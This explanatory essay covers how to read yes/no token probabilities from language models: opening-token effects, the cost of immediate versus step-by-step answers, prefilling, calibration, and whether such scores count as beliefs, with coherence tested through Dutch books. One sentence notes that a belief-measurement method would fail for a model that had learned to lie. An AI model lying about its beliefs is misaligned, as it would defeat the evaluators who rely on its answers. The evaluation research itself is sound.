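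The choice of opening token had little effect on whether the model solved the problem. When Gemma had to start with its twentieth most probable token (average probability about 3 in 10 million), its accuracy was 96.63% instead of 96.66%. Qwen's accuracy fell more, from 96.4% to 90.1%. One likely reason the models favor one opening token so strongly is reinforcement learning that credits every token of a successful solution equally, so a habitual "Let" gains probability along with the steps that solved the problem. Kim and No found that the top opening token's probability rose steadily during this kind of training.

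If a model begins its answer to a yes/no question with "Let", then "Yes" and "No" share the remaining probability, which may be less than 1%. They may not appear among the 20 tokens that a commercial interface returns. If the model answers directly instead, an equally sharp distribution would put nearly all the probability on one answer word and push yes-scores towards 0 or 1. Results on word problems can't establish how often each case occurs on yes/no questions, so an evaluator has to check the answer mass for the model being tested.

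Answers are harder to read from the next-token probabilities of reasoning models, because their first token begins a reasoning trace. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues note in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) that users can no longer switch off reasoning in the flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

### What an immediate answer costs

Ariel and colleagues compared two ways of getting a direct answer. For a requested answer, they asked the model to give its final answer without any working. For a forced answer, they began the answer for the model and usually let it write at most 16 more tokens. A forced answer is written text rather than a comparison of probabilities, but like a next-token score, it leaves no room for working.

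The table shows their results for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, on 100 questions from each test with reasoning mode off. The last column gives the share of requested answers that were long (more than 16 tokens, or more than 64 on HotpotQA, where the forced answer could also be up to 64 tokens long).

| Test | Forced | Requested | Step by step | Long requested answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 90.2% | 94.9% | 96.3% | 76% |
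| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 83.9% | 95.5% | 98.9% | 76% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language) | 75.9% | 84.0% | 92.0% | 39% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several passages) | 63.9% | 63.5% | 66.0% | 1% |

The model scored 6 points lower on school maths when it answered immediately than when it reasoned step by step, and 15 or 16 points lower on the next two tests. It scored only 2 points lower on HotpotQA, which mostly requires finding facts in the passages. Smaller models' scores dropped far more. Across 29 open models, the median accuracy on school maths was 25.9% when the models were forced to answer immediately and 91.9% when they reasoned step by step.

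On the first three tests, the requested answers fell in between because the model often did the working anyway. On HotpotQA, where it rarely wrote a long answer, the requested answers were no better than the forced ones. The open models also did the working anyway, answering at length a third of the time on school maths even when told "Do not show any working under any circumstances". On MATH-500, their long requested answers were right 38.0% of the time, against 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions. Their short ones were right 24.3% of the time, slightly below the 27.9% for forced answers. So most of the written answer's advantage came from questions where the model wrote more than an answer.

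Starting the model's reply for it, called prefilling, can change the answer for other reasons too. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rarely showed any working on MATH-500, yet it got 36.2% right when asked for the answer and 50.7% when its reply was prefilled. Lei and colleagues found that prefilling lowered accuracy on yes/no questions, so its effect has to be measured separately for each model.

Most of the questions in these tests have more than two possible answers. On yes/no questions a guess is right half the time, so the loss in accuracy should be smaller in percentage points. There is probably no loss when comparing 7 and 5, but there may well be one when the question involves 17 × 23.

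### Reading the score after the reasoning

If the evaluator lets a reasoning model finish its trace before comparing "Yes" with "No", the result is the probability of yes given that one trace. To estimate how likely the model is to answer yes overall, the evaluator has to average over several traces,

P(yes) ≈ (1/n) Σ P(yes | trace i),

where the sum runs over n sampled traces. Suppose that seven of ten traces conclude yes, each followed by a yes-score of 0.999, and three conclude no, each followed by a score of 0.001. The average is 0.70, which is just the share of traces that concluded yes. Counting the written answers would have given the same figure. The freedom from sampling noise is gone as well, since with ten traces the standard error is about 14 percentage points.

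Scores read after reasoning tend towards such extremes. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) asked a model that reads images to reason about and answer 200 maths questions, then to do so again with everything it had written still in the context. The log-probabilities of its answers were clearly below zero the first time and close to zero, meaning near-certainty, the second time. A model doesn't normally have its own earlier answer in the context, but the paper argues that a single trace has the same effect to a lesser degree, even if it never states the answer word for word. On another set of image questions, the model tended to give an answer a higher probability the more often the trace mentioned it, even when the answer was wrong. A score read after reasoning therefore partly measures how strongly the trace already points to one conclusion.

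The model has often reached that conclusion well before it answers. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) collected trial answers from five reasoning models after each step of their reasoning. Between 41% and 52% of the reasoning tokens came after the first step at which the trial answer matched the final one. On yes/no questions, this measure would exaggerate how early a model decides, because a random trial answer would match the final one half the time.

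### Choosing which answer to use

Ariel and colleagues conclude that neither of their direct answers is right for every purpose. The same is true of the score and the written answer, so the following procedure begins with what the result will be used for.

1. **Decide what the result is for.** To predict what users will see, take the written answer, produced with the same system message, temperature and reasoning setting that users will have. To find out what the model can judge without working, take the immediate score.
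2. **Collect both on about 200 of the real questions.** Record the yes-score, the answer mass, the most probable first token and the whole reply. If the two answers differ on 5% of the questions, that estimate has a standard error of about 1.5 points.
3. **Read the replies that disagree.** Check the token list and the parser first, then sort what is left into openings, refusals, reasoning and changes of mind.
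4. **Deal with openings through the prompt.** Try a stricter instruction, and a neutral prefix only if the answer mass stays low. Then check that the prefix hasn't changed the answers to questions that the model already answered directly.
5. **Count refusals as a third outcome** if users would see them. Prefill past them only to learn which answer the model leans towards.
6. **Find out how often the model works before answering.** On maths questions, Ariel and colleagues could estimate a model's share of long replies almost perfectly from 50 questions. If the share is high and users will see the working, let the model write it and count the final answers over several samples. If the aim is to test immediate judgment, keep the score and report it as an answer without working.

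For "Is 7 greater than 5?", the score and the written answer should agree, and a mismatch probably points to a mistake in the code or the prompt. For "Is 17 × 23 greater than 400?", it is unsurprising if the score is wrong and the written answer is right, and the evaluator can report both.

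## What the probability means

A yes-score of 0.9 for "Is 7 greater than 5?" means that when the model samples its next token at temperature 1 and gets an answer token, that token will be a form of "yes" nine times out of ten. The score alone doesn't show that the model is 90% sure of the answer.

The probability can also be read in two stronger ways, as a forecast or as a degree of belief (a credence). As a forecast, 0.9 means that "yes" is the right answer to 90% of the questions that get that score. An evaluator can test this by checking the answers. As a degree of belief, 0.9 describes how strongly the model believes that 7 is greater than 5. Checking answers can't show whether the model has such a belief, because a system could be right 90% of the time without believing anything.

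*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) defends only the narrow reading. It points out that "this token comes next" and "this assertion is true" are different events, so a model can predict the next token perfectly and still give a false statement a high probability. If 80% of the people who answer a question online give the same wrong answer, a model that predicted their text perfectly would give that answer a probability of 0.8.

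### The Minimal Assent Connection

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-developed case for reading the score as belief. It ties a model's credence in a proposition p to the model's probability of answering "yes" to "Is it the case that p?", a link it calls the Minimal Assent Connection.

The definition has the same form as the yes-score, but it counts every reply that agrees or disagrees, including "sure" and "I couldn't agree more":

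cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)),

where as(p) is the total probability of all replies that assent to p, and ds(p) is the total for all replies that dissent. Nobody can list every such reply, so they suggest using only "yes" and "no" in practice. That approximation is the yes-score, and they leave it to experiment to show how close it comes.

They give two reasons for the definition. It is general, because it needs only the model's own token probabilities and works for any proposition. It is also natural, because a model that is more confident of p should be more likely to answer "yes", other things being equal. Generality makes the definition convenient, but it isn't evidence that the result measures belief. The argument therefore depends mostly on the assumption that other things are equal, and most of the objections describe cases where they aren't.

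The definition also presupposes that the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that a belief is a state that is defective if it is false. Training rewards a base model only for predicting text, so a false internal state that helped with prediction would not be defective. On this view, base models generally have no beliefs, though the formula still produces a number for them. Models whose later training rewards truthfulness may have beliefs, although Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters can only reward what they think is true.

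### Objections and replies

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, reject the same formula. They object that it ignores "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely", which also express an attitude to the proposition. If "yes" has a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.10 and "probably" 0.60, the yes-score is 0.75, the same as if the 0.60 belonged to an unrelated word such as "triangle". Counting "probably" as a yes would raise the score to 0.90, but that treats a hedge as full agreement, and they see no obvious way to give it a partial weight.

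Hofweber and colleagues leave phrases like "I am quite sure that p" out of their measure of credence so that they can test whether a model's expressions of confidence match its credence. Counting those phrases as part of the credence would spoil the test. This is a fair reason to exclude them, but it doesn't show that what remains is the model's credence. In practice, hedges get little probability when the prompt demands yes or no, and a low answer mass shows when they get more.

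A harder problem is that models give different probabilities after equivalent questions, such as "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed ..." Always asking "Is it the case that p?" produces a single number but doesn't explain why that wording is the right one. An evaluator could average over several wordings, but Keeling and Street reply that this would also need justification. People's answers also shift with the wording of a question, so some variation is compatible with having beliefs. But because of this variation, the second decimal place of a yes-score is not a very reliable measure of belief.

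Temperature also changes the number. A yes-score of 0.90 at a temperature of 1 becomes 0.99 at 0.5 and 0.75 at 2, and the user chooses the temperature. Keeling and Street think this objection can be answered, at least for sampled replies, by using the temperature at which the developers trained the model, typically 1.

It is unclear whether a model's response bias should count as part of its belief. Gemma-2-2B answered "Yes" to nearly every question about decimals, so under the formula it believes both that 9.9 is greater than 9.11 and that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Hofweber and colleagues can accept this, because their definition doesn't require assent to "not p" to match dissent from p. They would treat a mismatch as a failure of the model's rationality rather than a flaw in the definition. That seems too generous to the definition when the model prefers a particular word. If a model leans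 toward "yes" but not toward "true", the lean is more plausibly a measurement error, and the bias-corrected score is the better candidate for a credence.

Training can also change how readily a model commits to an answer without changing how good its evidence is. Suppose the evidence available to a model makes "yes" 70% likely to be right, and training rewards right answers. If the model answers "yes" with probability q, its chance of being right is

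0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is highest when q is 1. The training therefore pushes the yes-score toward 1 on a question where a sensible credence is 0.7. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, make the general point that different phases of training call for different and possibly conflicting output distributions. This is awkward for Hofweber and colleagues, because the later training that might give a model beliefs can also distort the number that is supposed to measure their strength.

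Wagner and Abend recommend having the model state a probability as part of its answer. Keeling and Street doubt that stated probabilities reveal credences either, since each one is a random draw from several the model could have written, and models learn to imitate how people talk about their confidence. They conclude that language models may plausibly have credences but the evidence is inconclusive. Probes can recover whether a statement is true from a model's activations, but this doesn't show that the model has a degree of confidence in the statement.

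Hofweber and colleagues define only "revealed belief", the kind that shows in a model's answers, and they acknowledge that their method would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

### Checking calibration

Whether the score works as a forecast is an easier question. A model's yes-scores are calibrated if "yes" is the right answer to about 90% of the questions with scores near 0.9, about 60% of those near 0.6, and so on. To check this, an evaluator sorts questions with known answers into bins by yes-score, then compares the average score in each bin with the share of questions whose answer is yes. A plot of one against the other is called a reliability diagram, and calibrated scores lie on its diagonal. Suppose 1,000 questions give these results:

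| Yes-score | Questions | Average score | Answer is yes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 400 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 200 | 0.60 | 55% | 0.05 |
| Above 0.8 | 400 | 0.95 | 88% | 0.07 |

The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of questions:

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.058.

This model is overconfident at both ends. Real tests usually have ten or more bins, and each needs many questions. With 100 questions in a bin and a true share of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points.

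A model can be well calibrated without being able to tell true from false. On a balanced test, a model that gives every question a score of 0.5 has no calibration error. Calibration also depends on the prompt and the set of questions. If a model gives every true comparison of four-digit integers a score of 0.9 and every false one 0.1, any comparison it scores 0.9 on that test is certain to be true, but the same score might be much weaker evidence on decimals.

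An evaluator who has questions with known answers can correct poor calibration without changing the model. If "yes" is right for 75% of the questions where the model gives it a probability near 0.9, the evaluator can report 0.75 for similar questions that score near 0.9. The new number is a better forecast, but reporting it almost certainly doesn't change what the model believes.

In the classic 2022 result, Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was mostly well calibrated. They hoped to build honest systems that assess their own confidence accurately, and Keeling and Street take this as a sign that researchers mean such talk of confidence literally. Results since then have been mixed. *Coherence Under Commitment* measured small models' calibration error on the logic problems for which they gave definite answers, and found 0.310 for TinyLlama-1.1B and 0.089 for Qwen2.5-3B, though the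 second figure is based on only about 15 problems.

### Marbles and dice

Some prompts include the odds, so an evaluator can compare the token probabilities with a known figure. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick et al., 2024) introduced the marble test in which GPT-4o-mini's choice depended on the order of the colors. In one of the paper's examples, the bag holds 98 blue and 99 red marbles, so the chance of drawing red is 99/197, or about 50.3%. GPT-4o assigned "red" a probability of 99.7%.

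In one study, a model counts as calibrated if its token probabilities match the odds in the text, which is a different test from comparing its confidence with its accuracy. By this standard, all 12 models did badly on 165,000 problems about marbles of two colors. A rule that always gave 70% to the more numerous color came closer to the true odds than any of the models, and so did choosing the probabilities at random. Instruction tuning made models much more likely to name one of the two colors at all, but it also concentrated the probability on one of them, lowering the entropy of the answers by 0.50 bits on average (a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit).

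Kensho, the company where the study began, later ran 10,000 new examples on each of several newer OpenAI models, with reasoning switched off for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 always favored the more numerous color, while GPT-4.1-mini almost always favored the one listed first in the prompt. None was calibrated in this sense, and GPT-4o still had the smallest average error.

GPT-4.1-mini's habit is worse than GPT-5.2's. Anyone who has to name one color should name the more numerous one, so GPT-5.2's choices are consistent with knowing the odds exactly, while GPT-4.1-mini's choices don't depend on the odds. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being 99% confident of something from believing that its chance is 99%. A model could believe that the chance of red is 50.3% and still write "red" every time. Lovering and colleagues instructed the tuned models to match their outputs to the numbers, so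 the result is a failure to follow that instruction, but it is weak evidence of what the models believe about marbles.

In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?*, Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues (2024) measured both a model's "stated answer" and its "revealed belief". For the stated answer, they asked a multiple-choice question such as "What is the probability that the die falls on face 2?" For the revealed belief, they had the model complete "The die lands on face" and compared the probabilities of the possible numbers with the true odds. They used dice, coins and random choices in more than 500 settings.

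The larger models almost always gave the right probability for a single fair die, but their completions favored the first face. Among the base models, the largest error on any one face averaged between 0.06 and 0.17. It rose to between 0.13 and 0.41 when the text mentioned an earlier roll, even though the text made clear the rolls were independent.

Completions did better than stated answers when the prompt gave partial information. When the models were told the result was even, they gave odd faces almost no probability, but their stated answers were often wrong. When a four-sided die had landed on an even face greater than 2, 10 of the 11 models compared got the stated answer wrong at least 95% of the time. The two methods use different error measures, so the figures don't show how much better the completions were.

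A completion predicts what someone will write, and people who write about dice may not mention every face equally often. A model's preference for 1 could therefore be a good prediction of text, a poor belief about dice, or a habit of naming the first option. Mondal and colleagues assume too much when they describe the completions as the models' exact beliefs.

### Coherence and sure losses

Another test doesn't require known answers. Degrees of belief should follow the rules of probability, a property called coherence. Suppose a model gives "Is 7 greater than 5?" a yes-score of 0.9 and "Is 5 greater than 7?" a yes-score of 0.4. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the scores should sum to 1, but they sum to 1.3.

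Someone who used these scores as betting prices could be made to lose money. Suppose a ticket for each claim pays 1 if the claim is true. A buyer who took the scores as fair prices would pay 0.9 for one ticket and 0.4 for the other. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the buyer spends 1.3, receives 1, and loses 0.3 whichever claim is true. If the scores summed to less than 1, the seller could make a guaranteed profit by buying both tickets instead. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book, and the statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that probabilities allow one exactly when they are incoherent.

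Incoherence also makes the probabilities less accurate. The Brier score, a standard measure of error, adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For 0.9 and 0.4 it is 0.1² + 0.4² = 0.17. Lowering both numbers by 0.15, to 0.75 and 0.25, makes them sum to 1 and reduces the score to 0.125. The score would fall by the same 0.045 if 5 were the larger number. Hofweber and colleagues use a general version of this argument, from the philosopher James Joyce, to conclude that models trained for truthfulness ought to be coherent. They don't extend the requirement to base models, which learn from text that contradicts itself.

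*Coherence Under Commitment*, one of two 2026 studies that tested coherence with token probabilities, scores whether a statement follows from the premises and whether its negation does. Neither has to follow, so the two scores are incoherent only if they sum to more than 1. TinyLlama's scores summed to 1.698 on average and to more than 1 on every problem. A strong lean toward "yes" may be the whole explanation, since a yes-score of about 0.85 on every question, whatever its content, would produce that average.

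In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used questions with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. They asked whether each label was right and whether it was not right, which gave 480 pairs. The two probabilities in each pair should sum to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, they compared first-token yes-scores with probabilities the model stated in its reply. They also tested Jev, a closed model from TypeSafe that returns a probability instead of text.

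| Probabilities | Average distance of the sum from 1 | Average sum | "No" to both | "Yes" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, first token | 0.293 | 0.74 | 196 | 4 |
| Qwen, stated | 0.122 | 1.05 | 10 | 47 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 1.05 | 1 | 31 |

The same model erred in opposite directions depending on how Li and colleagues obtained the probability. If both numbers measured the same credence, they should at least err in the same direction. The answer mass was high, with a median of 0.968, so a badly chosen position can't explain the first row. Uncertainty alone can't explain it either, because Qwen's first-token scores were about as incoherent when they were extreme as when they were close to 0.5. But people disagree on many of the questions, so the errors may be smaller on plain arithmetic. A test set with each pair of numbers in both orders makes this easy to check.

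Stated probabilities are also open to Dutch books. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models to state the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which sum to 0.7833, but gave the combined range 0.8167. Betting one third of a unit on each of the two ranges and one third of a unit against the combined range guarantees a profit of 0.011.

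Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. For the scores of 0.9 and 0.4, this would be 0.15. It averaged 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, with the other models in between. More coherent models also tended to make more accurate forecasts. For GPT-OSS-120B, adding a note that the user's gut feeling was "around 70%" made the forecasts much less coherent, while asking about all 14 ranges at once removed nearly all the incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherent answers may not reflect a model's beliefs, and that a forecaster who is certain of something absurd can be perfectly coherent.

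Correcting for bias by asking each question both ways also makes the two scores coherent, for example by changing 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.79 and 0.21. Corrected scores always sum to 1, so their sum no longer tests the model, but relations between other questions still do. "7 is greater than 5" implies "7 is greater than 4", so the first statement shouldn't score higher than the second. When Li and colleagues checked implications between their labels, Qwen's first-token scores broke this rule by more than 0.05 in 14.5% of cases, and Jev's probabilities did so in 8.4%.
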